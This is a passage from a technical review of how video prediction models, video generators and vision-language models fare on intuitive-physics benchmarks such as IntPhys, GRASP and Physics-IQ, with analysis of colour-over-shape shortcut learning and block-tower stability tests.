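Their model is a recurrent network, which carries a compact summary of the video from one frame to the next. They trained it on 100,000 simulated videos of two blocks in a grey room, each 20 frames long and 64 pixels wide. The software varied the colours, the rotation of both blocks, the size of the lower one, the offset between them and the camera angle. The upper block was a cube in half of the videos and L-shaped in the other half. The model received no labels and learned only to predict the videos.

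For each rule, the team made 80 pairs of videos that began with the same frame. In an overlap pair, the upper block rests on the lower one by a small margin. It falls in one video and, impossibly, stays up in the other. The model saw the first two frames and predicted the rest. The team measured surprise as how improbable the actual pixels were according to the model, and counted a pair as correct if the impossible video had the higher surprise in most frames.

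After training, the model got most of the pairs right for three of the four rules. In their text, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues don't name the rule it failed, but it was probably type of contact, the rule that a block must be on top of another, not just against its side. They give contact and shape as examples of success, and their illustration of an accurate prediction is a pair for the remaining rule, overlap.

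The model improved on all the rules at about the same rate, with no sign of a stage in which it used the contact rule. A network in that stage would score well on contact but well below 50% on overlap, because it would predict that a barely overlapping block stays up and would therefore show more surprise at the fall than at the impossible event. Shape, which infants learn last, ended up with the second-highest score. If the model did fail on type of contact, it may have had a specific difficulty with blocks that touch side by side, which is much narrower than a general rule that touching is enough.

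Schulze Buschoff and colleagues also tested whether the infants' order appears as a network's capacity grows, by training versions of the model that could keep different amounts of information in the summary. The most restricted version performed much like the least restricted one, so increasing capacity didn't produce the infants' order either. They mention an earlier study by Binz and Endres in which networks learned support rules in the infants' order. Those networks were simpler, worked on two-dimensional scenes and were trained with labels for whether the blocks were stable.

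Differences in experience could explain the mismatch between the model and infants. The model's training videos included every kind of arrangement from the start, whereas young infants rarely see an object touch a surface and fall. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues make a similar argument about collisions. At about 8 months, infants judge tall, upright objects to be immovable, probably because many of the upright things they meet are walls and furniture. The model never showed this bias, and its training videos contained nothing that would have produced it.

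The three passes are weaker evidence of physical knowledge than they seem. In the overlap pairs, the possible video always ends with the upper block falling and the impossible one with it staying put. If the other pairs follow the same pattern, a model that expected every upper block to fall would pass all four rules. The failure on one rule suggests that the model didn't simply expect this, but the pairs can't show how well it recognises a stable arrangement. Adding the other half of the IntPhys design, in which well-supported blocks either stay put or fall for no reason, would have tested this.

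The test videos also came from the same software as the training videos, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could judge blocks in another room or in a photograph. A colour shortcut is unlikely because the colours varied at random.

### V-JEPA, property by property

V-JEPA learned by predicting the features of large hidden regions in ordinary videos of people cooking, playing sports and handling objects. Without training on any of the benchmarks, it reached best average scores of 98% on IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

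*GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 tests based on infant experiments, each with 128 possible and 128 impossible simulated videos. Five of the tests involve gravity and one involves support. IntPhys doesn't test gravity or support, so V-JEPA's near-perfect score on it measures only its judgments of whether objects persist, move along continuous paths and keep their shape.

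The next table gives average scores for five medium-sized V-JEPA models trained only on instructional videos, and for 20 untrained networks.

| Benchmark | Property | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP | Support | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| GRASP | Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| GRASP | Object permanence | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| GRASP | Continuity | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| GRASP | Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| IntPhys | Object permanence | 85.7% | 51.4% |
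| IntPhys | Continuity | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| IntPhys | Shape constancy | 83.7% | 51.7% |
| InfLevel | Object permanence | 72.1% | 52.5% |

V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions in GRASP, or on gravity or solidity in InfLevel.

Models scored higher on support and gravity than on object permanence in GRASP, but far lower on gravity than on object permanence in InfLevel. The InfLevel result is weak evidence about whether models understand gravity, because a model that can't retain whether the cup had a bottom can't predict what should happen to the object.

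The 98.1% for support is the highest score in the table, but it comes from a single test. Jassim and colleagues define the concept as objects being stable on a platform and losing stability off it. A model can meet that standard by using the contact rule, or even by linking a gap under an object with downward motion, without judging whether the object's centre of mass lies past the edge. The untrained networks' scores on this test had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, so some probably came close to 70% without having learned anything. V-JEPA clearly learned something, but the test can't show that it learned the physical relation.

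V-JEPA's gravity score on GRASP may partly repeat its support score. Garrido and colleagues counted videos that involve two properties under both, and their example is gravity and support. If the support test is one of the five gravity tests, V-JEPA averaged about 69% on the other four, close to its score for object permanence.

The model may fail on colour constancy because its encoder discards much of an object's colour. Its prediction error would then stay low when a ball turns from red to blue, and it would also be less likely to use colour as a shortcut. Garrido and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the result would look the same if the encoder kept the colour but the predictor didn't use it.

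V-JEPA still did well on IntPhys when the model was smaller or trained on less video. A version with 115 million parameters scored over 85%. Another, trained on only 128 hours of unique video repeated many times, scored over 70% on every property tested. The kind of video mattered more. V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of hand movements, such as throwing or uncovering something.

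Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting features is the key to learning intuitive physics. Their main evidence is that VideoMAEv2, which trains in a similar way but predicts pixels, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. VideoMAEv2 also trained on different videos, so its low score may not be due only to predicting pixels. A later result from Bordes and colleagues weakens the conclusion further. They found that Cosmos scored 85% on IntPhys, close to the 87% of V-JEPA 2, a feature predictor. They class Cosmos with the pixel predictors because it works on compressed video meant for rebuilding the picture. Predicting learned features may help, but a model can score well on this benchmark without it.

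### Asking for the answer in words

Language models that accept video don't predict frames, so researchers have to ask them which event is impossible. Garrido and colleagues showed each pair of videos to Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked which one broke the laws of physics. Both models scored close to untrained networks. Qwen usually gave the two videos almost equal probability. Gemini didn't choose a video in 10% to 15% of cases, often answering that both were plausible. The researchers counted these responses as errors.

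A video model can fail a physics test because it misperceives the scene, not only because its physics is poor. Jassim and colleagues first tested whether seven early video language models could describe simple scenes. One version of Video-LLaMA named the colour of a ball correctly in 93% of videos but gave its direction of motion correctly in only 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four directions. A model that can't report which way a ball is rolling is unlikely to be able to judge whether its path is possible. All seven models scored at or below chance on the physics tests, while people scored about 80%. When the team described the events in text instead, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so a language model of that period could judge many of these events when it didn't have to interpret the video.

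Yes-or-no questions also allow a shortcut that ignores the video. Several of the models answered "yes" to almost everything in the simple scenes, which is correct for half of a balanced test. Scoring matched videos together prevents this. Each question is asked about two nearly identical videos for which the answers are opposite, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing then scores 25%, while always answering "yes" scores zero. A model that relies only on the question's wording, or on a single frame that both videos share, also scores zero because it has the same information both times. In 2025, Krojer and colleagues built a video question benchmark from such minimal pairs to defeat shortcuts based on single frames or text.

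This rule is stricter than the usual comparison of surprise because the model must judge both videos correctly, each on its own, and cannot rely on differences between them. V-JEPA's much higher error rate on unmatched videos suggests that its score would fall considerably under this rule.

### Longer occlusions and moving cameras

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because V-JEPA had scored nearly perfectly on the original IntPhys. The new benchmark keeps the design of four videos per scene but has realistic lighting, varied backgrounds and, in many scenes, a moving camera. In every scene the critical object is out of view for a while, either behind something or because the camera has turned away, and often for longer than in earlier benchmarks. IntPhys 2 tests permanence, immutability (an object keeps its form), continuity and solidity but, like the original, does not test support or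 gravity.

| Model | What it produces | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Features | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Features | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | Compressed video | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Text | 55.8% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
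| People | Ratings | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Bordes and colleagues ran most of the models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result for the main set, which can lift a score above 50% by chance. The main set has 506 pairs, from 253 scenes. A model that guessed would typically miss 50% by about 2.2 points, and the best of twelve independent attempts would score about 53.6%. The real attempts share the same videos and are far from independent, so this calculation overstates the effect of picking the best run, but the 53.8% scored by V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 could still be mostly luck. V-JEPA 2's 57.5% is too high to be mostly luck. V-JEPA 2 also did better than chance on the held-out set, where each model had only one run, but that set is too small to rule out luck.

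V-JEPA's success on IntPhys did not carry over to richer scenes, where its accuracy fell from 98% to 54%. The drop doesn't show that V-JEPA had used a shortcut on IntPhys, because scene complexity, camera movement and the length of the hidden periods all changed together. A model that processes about three seconds of video at a time will fail if an object stays hidden for longer, whatever it has learned about objects.

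The separate scores for fixed and moving cameras don't clearly distinguish these causes. V-JEPA 2 scored 75% on continuity when the camera moved and 58% when it didn't, even though fixed cameras are closer to the older benchmarks. Guessing would hardly ever produce 75% on the 68 moving-camera pairs. Bordes and colleagues suggest that the scenes for the two kinds of camera differ in other ways. If so, some cue in the moving-camera scenes may have made the impossible videos easier to detect. Testing models on plain IntPhys scenes where objects stay hidden longer, or on IntPhys 2 scenes where they are hidden very briefly, would show how much of the drop comes from memory.

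The gap between models and people is large, but the conditions were not equal. People first watched ten videos in which everything behaved normally, and three people voted on each test video. The language models were not shown the normal videos first, and their answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. Most of the models did worse when they received more frames. The scores date from 2025 and cover models that are now several generations old, so they can't show how well current language models would do.

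### Training on what children see

Infants learn about support and hidden objects from far less varied video than V-JEPA was trained on, which suggests that the kind of experience might matter more than the amount. To test this, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from head cameras worn by three young children (*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*).

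The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2. V-JEPA 2, trained on over a million hours of video, scored 52%. A VideoMAE model trained on the same children's videos scored 53%, and the V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of instructional videos scored 54%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for models like these. They suggest adding information about the child's own movements, since children can compare what they do with what they then see.

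The results don't give this conclusion much support, because every model scored close to chance, so the test can't show which training videos are better. The 128-hour model also scored near chance on IntPhys 2, yet it scored over 70% on every property of the original IntPhys. Testing the SAYCam model on that easier benchmark would have been more informative. The scores also depend on the testing procedure, since V-JEPA 2 scored 52% here and 57.5% in tests by Bordes and colleagues. Su and colleagues found that surprise rose and fell in nearly the same way for the possible and the impossible video of a pair, so a little noise could change which had the higher average. As they acknowledge, 472 hours is also a small part of what a child sees.

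Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got much better results from similar recordings, but with a different network and a much easier test. They trained their model on BabyView, 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children. In each training step, the model received one complete frame and a random 10% of a second frame, from less than half a second later, and had to reconstruct the rest. The first frame shows what things look like and the visible patches of the second show how they have moved, which encourages the network to treat appearance and motion separately.

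Aw and colleagues' physics test shows a hand interacting with one or two objects. The network receives the first frame, along with the hand's position in the second frame and some patches from its border that show the camera hasn't moved. It then predicts the rest of the second frame. A prediction counts as correct if it is closer to the real second frame than to the first, so the wrong answer is roughly that nothing has moved. Two of the five categories concern support, with the hand moving either the top or the bottom object.

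The network scored close to 100% in almost all categories, and it did about as well after training on 132 hours of video from a single child. V-JEPA 2 also came close to 100% with its usual training, but not when trained on BabyView. Children's video can therefore contain enough information for this test, but success also depends on how the network learns from it.

However, this test is much less demanding than IntPhys 2. It covers a fraction of a second, keeps everything visible and requires no memory. Aw and colleagues say that it doesn't cover object permanence. V-JEPA 2 is almost perfect on this test but only a little better than chance on IntPhys 2.

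A network could also pass this test with a contact rule. When a hand pulls the bottom object, the one on top comes along, much like the sausage on the board that the Border Collies learned to pull. A network that moves everything touching the pulled object will be right without distinguishing resting on something from leaning against it. It might even pass without moving the top object, because a picture in which only the bottom object has moved can still be closer to the real second frame than to the first. A useful conflict item would add another object that stands beside the pulled one, barely touching it, and stays behind when the hand pulls.

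The order in which the network's abilities appeared fits this suspicion. The network made 80% of its eventual improvement on the physics test within about 9% of training, but needed about 70% of training to get as far in marking out whole objects. Aw and colleagues warn that such differences partly reflect how hard each test is. Still, a network that passes the physics test long before it can reliably separate one object from another is probably using something simpler than a relation between two objects.

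## Video generators that follow colour before shape

V-JEPA predicts features, and its encoder may drop an object's colour. A video generator has to keep track of colour because it draws every pixel of the frames it predicts. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained generators on videos of simulated moving objects, then gave them objects with the colour from one group of training videos and the shape from another. The generators kept the colour and changed the shape.

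### Moving balls, with and without gravity

The generator used by Kang and colleagues has two parts. A compressor, already trained on ordinary images and video, turns a clip into a smaller set of numbers. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a new clip remains. They left the compressor unchanged and trained the diffusion model from scratch, so they knew every video it had learned from. The model received the first three frames of a 32-frame clip and had to generate the rest.

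The experiments used three simple tasks. In the first, a ball moves sideways at constant speed. In the second, two balls collide head-on and bounce apart. In the third, a ball moving sideways falls along a curve. Only the third involves gravity, and its strength is the same in every video.

The training balls had speeds between 1 and 4 and radii between 0.7 and 1.5, in a world 10 units wide. For constant motion, a model trained on three million clips had an average speed error of 0.012 on new clips from these ranges. The program that measured the speeds made an error of 0.010 on the true videos, so the model had almost no room to improve on these clips. With speeds or radii outside the training ranges, the same model's error was 0.427. Larger models and more data steadily reduced the error inside the training ranges but not the error outside them. In all three tasks, including the one with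 the falling ball, errors were far larger outside the training range than inside it.

Constant motion is among the simplest problems in physics. A generator could have predicted the ball's position correctly at any speed by measuring how far the ball moved between the second and third frames and repeating that shift for each later frame.

Kang and colleagues also trained models on clips with a gap in the range of speeds. When the training balls moved at either 1 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4, a ball that started at a speed in between tended to speed up or slow down towards one of those ranges. With a narrower gap, the model usually kept the right speed. For collisions, it handled missing combinations of speeds fairly well if the training data surrounded them, but not if they lay beyond the edge of the data.

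### New combinations of falling objects

The harder scenes come from PHYRE, a two-dimensional physics simulator, and all of them involve gravity. Balls, bars, sticks and a jar start at rest, then fall and collide. Each scene contains a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations, with 100,000 videos of each, and kept ten combinations for testing. Ten people then judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

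| Training combinations | Model size (parameters) | Judged implausible, familiar combinations | Judged implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 90 million | 3% | 24% |

Kang and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than the number of videos. The experiment can't fully separate the two, since ten times as many combinations also meant ten times as many videos. But the conclusion is plausible, because the model trained on six combinations had already mastered them, and more videos of those would probably not have taught it much about the others.

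These scenes contain objects that rest on others, and the jar can hold a ball, but the judges rated whole videos, so the percentages don't measure support or containment separately. In most of the failures, an object vanished or changed shape. For example, a jar lost its form while touching a bar, and a grey ball disappeared. In at least one other failure, a stick fell to the ground normally and then violated gravity. When a ball came down near the edge of a block, a difference of about a pixel could decide which way it went, and the model sometimes generated a plausible outcome that differed from the simulator's.

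### Colour, size, speed and shape in conflict

Kang and colleagues returned to the first task, constant motion, to find out which properties the generator relied on. The order of preference they found therefore comes from scenes without gravity. They took two properties at a time and gave each two values. The training videos contained only two of the four possible combinations, such as red balls and blue squares. The test clips began with the other two, blue balls and red squares.

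| Properties in conflict | What the generator kept | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Shape, in all 1,400 test clips |
| Size and shape | Size | Shape |
| Speed and shape | Speed | Shape |
| Colour and speed | Colour | Speed, by a large amount |
| Colour and size | Colour | Size, slightly |
| Size and speed | Both, in most clips | Speed somewhat more than size, at extreme values |

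The generator turned a blue ball into a blue square immediately after the three given frames, and a red square into a red ball. Both shapes and both colours were familiar from training, but these pairings were new. Objects kept their shape in every training video, and following that rule would have given the right answer here. The test clips are therefore conflict items, in which that rule and the colour cue lead to different shapes, and the generator followed colour every time.

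Kang and colleagues infer from these results that the generators follow colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. The positions of colour and shape are well supported, but the order of size and speed is less certain because the two hardly interfered with each other.

The conflict between colour and speed matters most for physics because it led the generator to violate the law of inertia. In training, fast balls were blue and slow balls were red. When the generator was given a slow blue ball, the ball sped up in the generated frames. In a control experiment where every ball was red, the generator preserved sizes and speeds accurately, even at extreme values, so the errors came from the conflict with colour rather than a general difficulty with unusual sizes or speeds.

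Kang and colleagues suggest that the order reflects how many pixels each property affects. Training penalises the diffusion model for differences between its compressed clip and the true one, and a wrong colour affects every point of the object. A square and a ball of the same width differ in only 21% of the square's pixels, all at the corners. Speed also has a small effect. If the 128-pixel frame shows the whole world, a ball with a speed of 1 moves 1.3 pixels per frame, while the colour of even the smallest training ball fills about 250 pixels.

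A ring and a ball of the same colour differ over a much larger area than a square and a ball do. If that area matters, a video generator should be more likely to preserve shape with a ring than with a square. A test with a blue ball and a red ring was consistent with this, as the red ring became either a red ball or a blue ring. The preference for colour over shape therefore depends on the shapes being compared and is not a fixed ranking inside the network.

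### Whether the generator copies the nearest example

Kang and colleagues conclude that their models don't learn general laws and instead imitate the closest training example. They base this on the colour tests and on an experiment in which they trained two models on clips of balls moving at speeds between 2.5 and 4. One model was trained only on balls moving right, while the other was also trained on mirrored clips of balls moving left. Given slower balls moving right, the first model always kept them moving right, usually too fast. The second occasionally made them turn round.

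The reversals suggest the model had no general rule of constant motion, but they don't fit very well with the idea that it copied the nearest training example. At a speed of 1, a ball has moved 2.6 pixels to the right by the third frame. The slowest training balls have moved 6.4 pixels left or right by then, so the closest example moves to the right. Perhaps the model had learned that balls move left or right at 2.5 or more, and a slow start left the direction somewhat uncertain.

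Other results also show that the model did more than copy whole videos. After training on clips in which only a square moved and clips in which only a ball bounced off a wall, a model correctly generated a clip in which both happened at once, which no training video had shown. The evidence better supports the claim that the model copies parts of videos and recombines them in space and time, which is how Kang and colleagues describe the successful combinations. When no training clip showed a red ball bouncing, the red ball sometimes disappeared after a collision.

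These results may not apply to much larger models, since the ones tested had at most 456 million parameters and trained on at most six million clips. Within the range Kang and colleagues tested, increasing scale didn't help with unfamiliar speeds, but it did help with unfamiliar combinations, and most new scenes in ordinary video are probably new combinations of familiar things. A commercial generator trained on a large part of the internet's video may rarely need to generate a speed outside its training range.

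The scenes are also unnaturally simple. The objects were plain and came in two colours, and colour predicted shape perfectly, which almost never happens in real life. Cars and cups come in many colours, so a model trained on natural video has much less reason to infer shape from colour. The experiment shows how a generator behaves when colour perfectly predicts shape, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in natural video.

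Pretraining might also help, since millions of real videos show objects of every colour keeping their shape. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, a public pretrained generator, on constant motion. Its speed error was 0.051 inside the training range and 0.908 outside it, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for one of their own models trained from scratch. So pretraining didn't fix the problem with unfamiliar speeds, but they don't report the colour tests for this model. They repeated several of those tests with the compressor from CogVideo, another public generator, and found the same order, but they again trained the diffusion part from scratch. It is therefore still unknown whether a fully pretrained generator would turn a blue ball into a square.

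### Why an easy cue wins

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models that can learn from examples, already shows the effect. Suppose it has to say whether a tower stands ($y = 1$) or falls ($y = -1$), and receives two numbers. The first, $r$, gives the physical relation and is 1 for a stable tower and −1 for an unstable one. The second, $c$, gives the colour and is 3 for red and −3 for blue. In training, all stable towers are red and all unstable ones are blue, so both numbers are always right, but colour is three times as strong. The model multiplies each number by a weight and turns the total into a probability:

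$$s = w_r\, r + w_c\, c, \qquad P(\text{stands}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

Both weights start at zero. At each training step, a weight changes in proportion to its input and to the probability that the model still gives to the wrong answer. That probability is the same for both weights, so the colour weight grows three times as fast and equals $3a$ when the relation's weight is $a$.

For a stable red tower, the relation now contributes $a \times 1 = a$ to the total and colour contributes $3a \times 3 = 9a$. Colour supplies 90% of the total because its stronger input makes its weight grow faster and is then multiplied by that larger weight. If someone reverses the colours, a stable tower gets a total of $a - 9a = -8a$, and the model is wrong about every tower.

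The model would be right every time on grey towers, for which $c = 0$. Once it has trained until its total for a stable red tower is 5, it is 99% sure that the tower is stable, and its relation weight is 0.5. It then calls a stable grey tower stable with a probability of 62%, and a stable blue one unstable with a probability of 98%. The model uses both balance and colour but relies much more on colour. A test that removed the colour cue would therefore suggest that it judges balance, and one that reversed the cue would suggest that it judges only colour.

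Now let colour be right for only 90% of the training towers, while the relation is still always right. In the first step, the conflict items partly cancel the aligned ones, so the average push on the colour weight is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 2.4$ times the push on the relation's weight. Colour still wins. A model that moves its weights by the full average push at every step develops like this:

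| Training step | Relation weight | Colour weight | Colour's share of the evidence on aligned items | Conflict items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 88% | All wrong |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 64% | All wrong |
| 10 | 1.53 | 0.48 | 48% | All right |
| About 33,000 | 9.9 | 0.37 | 10% | All right |

The model soon assigns high probability to the correct answers for the aligned items, which then hardly change the weights. It still misclassifies the conflict items, so they drive most of the updates, pushing the colour weight down and the relation's weight up. The colour weight settles near 0.37 while the relation's weight keeps growing, so the relation eventually has practically all the weight. But colour's share takes tens of thousands of steps to fall to 10%, although training accuracy is perfect from the tenth step. Stopping when accuracy stopped improving would therefore leave a model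 that still relied heavily on colour.

The first version of the example has no conflict items, so training never discourages the model from following colour, however long it lasts. The same lack of conflict items probably explains why Xie and Alanwar could reduce their model's false prediction of a coin by adding clips in which the coin disappears before the hand closes.

### The same preference in other networks

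*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) set up a similar conflict for networks that classify pictures. The pictures showed simple figures that varied in colour, size, shape and orientation. In training, all four properties always indicated the same one of three classes. In the test pictures, they indicated different classes, so each answer showed which property the network had used.

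All three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues trained relied almost exclusively on colour. When colour determined the correct class, accuracy was close to 100%. When any other property determined it, a simple feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored about 33%, which is what a network that uses only colour would get. A ResNet also learned a little about size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was left out, the networks relied on size instead. Kang and colleagues also found the order colour, then size, then shape, though with a different task and different networks.

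Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference for colour to simplicity. A rule that uses colour has a short description, and previous research suggests that far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to end at a simple rule. On these pictures, it is hard to tell whether simplicity or the number of affected pixels explains the preference, because both would lead a network to use colour.

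*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from its input. In one experiment, each picture contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the class. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object's colour, even when the smaller object's colour was the more reliable clue. Because both clues were colours, and therefore about equally simple, the result shows that the number of pixels matters by itself. This supports the explanation that Kang and colleagues gave for their generator.

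Hermann and colleagues also made artificial data without pictures, in which they could control exactly how reliable and how available each feature was. The more reliable feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. They measured how much more each network relied on the other, more available feature than the best possible classifier would. Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were close to the best possible classifier.

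Logistic regression is a linear model, but its result here differs from the one in the red towers example because the data differ. When two features are both always right, many combinations of weights fit the data, and the model ends up with the one that training reaches first. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, even the better feature is wrong 10% of the time, so no combination fits every example and there is a single best set of weights. Making a feature three times as strong only makes its best weight a third as large, so after enough training its strength no longer affects the answers. The example in which colour is right 90% of the time lies in between, because the linear model starts with a strong preference for colour and slowly gives it up.

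Real networks are less likely to give up the colour rule. In the example, the model receives the physical relation as an already computed number, but a network shown a tower must first work out the blocks' joint centre of mass. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks relied on a feature with a simple, linear link to the answer rather than a more reliable one that needed a more complicated calculation. A large network may also memorise a few conflict items individually and keep the colour rule for everything else, which a model with two weights can't do.

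Neural networks don't always favour colour over shape, however. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* describes models trained on ImageNet that learned new categories from a single example and grouped objects by shape more than by colour. In photographs of everyday objects, colour is highly available but usually a poor predictor of category. For towers, this suggests that a colour shortcut is a danger mainly when the training data link colour to stability, which ShapeStacks avoids by using random colours. By the same reasoning, the overlap between neighbouring blocks could still be a shortcut, because it is easier to work out than a joint centre of mass and random colours don't make it less predictive.

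### Falling and resting objects in current generators

Commercial generators often produce convincing physics. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3, when asked for a basketball bouncing downstairs, can produce a video in which the ball obeys gravity and deforms as it lands. But many videos of bouncing basketballs exist, and the prompt mentions the bouncing. In *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues raise this problem with a falling apple, which may fall because the model has learned how such scenes develop or simply because the prompt called for it.

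*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a benchmark of 396 videos showing 66 physical events, each filmed twice from three angles. A generator receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of those seconds, and in most cases a description that doesn't reveal the outcome. It then produces the next five seconds. Software compares these with the real continuation by where, when and how much things move, and by how much the pixels differ. A score of 100% means that the generated video matches the real one as well as the two recordings of the same event match each other.

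Some of the events work as conflict items. One shows a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator that has learned only that rows of dominoes fall from end to end will show the whole row falling, but in the real event the dominoes past the duck stay standing.

The best of eight model versions from six generators, including OpenAI's Sora and Runway Gen 3, scored 29.5% in early 2025. Motamed and colleagues found no relationship between physical accuracy and how realistic the videos looked. With only eight versions to compare, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, but the result shows that a video can look realistic and still have incorrect physics.

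Not all of the low scores reflect poor physics. A generator given a single frame can't determine how fast something is already moving, and a video loses points if a ball follows the right path slightly too late. The total score also combines results for gravity, collisions, liquids, magnets and shadows, so it can't show how well a generator handles support.

Other benchmarks score gravity separately, but their criteria can be loose. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives a generated video one point for gravity if nothing in it floats or otherwise violates gravity. A generator could earn that point by moving anything with a gap beneath it downwards, at any speed. It would wrongly make a hanging lamp fall, but this error would appear only if the test included such a lamp.

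*Apple-π* (2026) is a stricter test. Its 400 videos, most of them simulated, show spheres, cubes, cylinders and cones in ten kinds of mechanical scene, including free fall, thrown objects, slopes and objects at rest. The first frame lists masses, speeds and other quantities. Besides generating the motion, a model has to copy out these quantities, pick out the relevant objects, choose the right formula and draw the scene at a given moment. Seedance 2.0 did best of the five video generators tested, with an overall score of 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives more detail for three of the others.

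| Model | Copying the quantities | Choosing the formula | Generating the motion | All tasks, gravity scenes | All tasks, rest and constant motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 0.645 | 0.009 | 0.149 | 0.245 | 0.344 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.230 | 0.027 | 0.155 | 0.128 | 0.272 |
| VBVR-Wan2.2 | 0.923 | 0.001 | 0.201 | 0.347 | 0.459 |

The gravity scores average all five tasks, including copying numbers, so they don't measure falling alone. VBVR-Wan2.2 scores higher than Wan2.2 on gravity scenes, but much of its overall advantage comes from copying the quantities and picking out objects, and the two differ far less in the motion they generate. The near-zero scores for choosing a formula are also hard to interpret, because the generator has to write its choice legibly in the last frame of a video, which it could fail to do even if it drew a fall perfectly.

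All three models did better on scenes with objects at rest or in constant motion than on gravity scenes. For an object at rest, a generator only has to repeat the first frame, without judging whether anything holds the object up. A fairer test of support would pair each resting object with a nearly identical one whose centre of mass is just past the edge. A generator that repeated the first frame would then get one of the two wrong.

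*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current generators capture regularities, such as objects generally falling, but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. The benchmark scores fit that description, but they can't show which regularities a generator uses. Kang and colleagues could identify them because they chose every training video and knew which colour went with which shape. Only the companies that make commercial generators have that information about them. Researchers could still test a public generator by fine-tuning it on clips in which red blocks always have support and blue blocks never do, then having it continue a clip that begins with a blue block resting squarely on a table.

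## Vision-language models fine-tuned on block towers

Outside researchers didn't choose the huge collection of pictures and text that a vision-language model first learned from, but they can fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small set of examples they do choose, such as pictures of towers with the right answers. They then test the model on pictures or questions that differ from those examples in a known way.

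In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the picture into features, a projection layer converts these into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. To save memory during fine-tuning, researchers often keep the original weights fixed and train small adapters, which are extra matrices whose output is added to that of the existing layers.

### Other heights, photographs and pyramids

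In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each fine-tuned version was trained on 10,000 pictures of coloured blocks in a grey room. The towers had two to seven blocks of random size, rotation and offset, with smaller offsets for taller towers so that about half the towers of each height stayed standing. Some versions were trained on towers of two to four blocks and others on towers of five to seven.

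The 7B model scored at about chance before fine-tuning. After training on the shorter towers, both sizes scored 68% to 83% on new towers of the same heights, where people scored 62% to 71%. Accuracy fell as the towers grew beyond four blocks but stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning. Versions trained on towers of five to seven blocks did no better on those heights than versions trained only on shorter towers. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' networks, these models were trained on more than one height, which may be why they generalized better to new heights.

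The models did worse on photographs. The 7B model trained on towers of two to four blocks was tested on 100 of Lerer and colleagues' pictures of real towers. The question and tower heights were the same as in training, but the model beat chance only on four-block towers. Some versions scored below 50% at some heights. They may have relied on a cue that suggested the wrong answer in photographs, but with only about 33 pictures per height, the low scores could also be due to random variation.

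A second task used pyramids with one red block, and the model had to say whether any other block would fall if the red one were removed. In the smallest pyramid, two blocks support a third, so removing a bottom block leaves a tower of two. Anyone who can answer the pyramid question should therefore be able to judge a two-block tower. Versions trained on pyramids improved on pyramids of every size but did poorly on towers, and versions trained on towers did poorly on pyramids. A version trained on a mixture did well on both, so the model had enough capacity for both tasks.

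The pyramids may contain a cue that towers lack. A block in the middle of a row helps hold up two blocks, while one at the end helps hold up only one. A model could improve on pyramids by using the red block's position in its row, which wouldn't help with towers. The failure to transfer is consistent with this shortcut, but the experiment doesn't identify the rule the model used.

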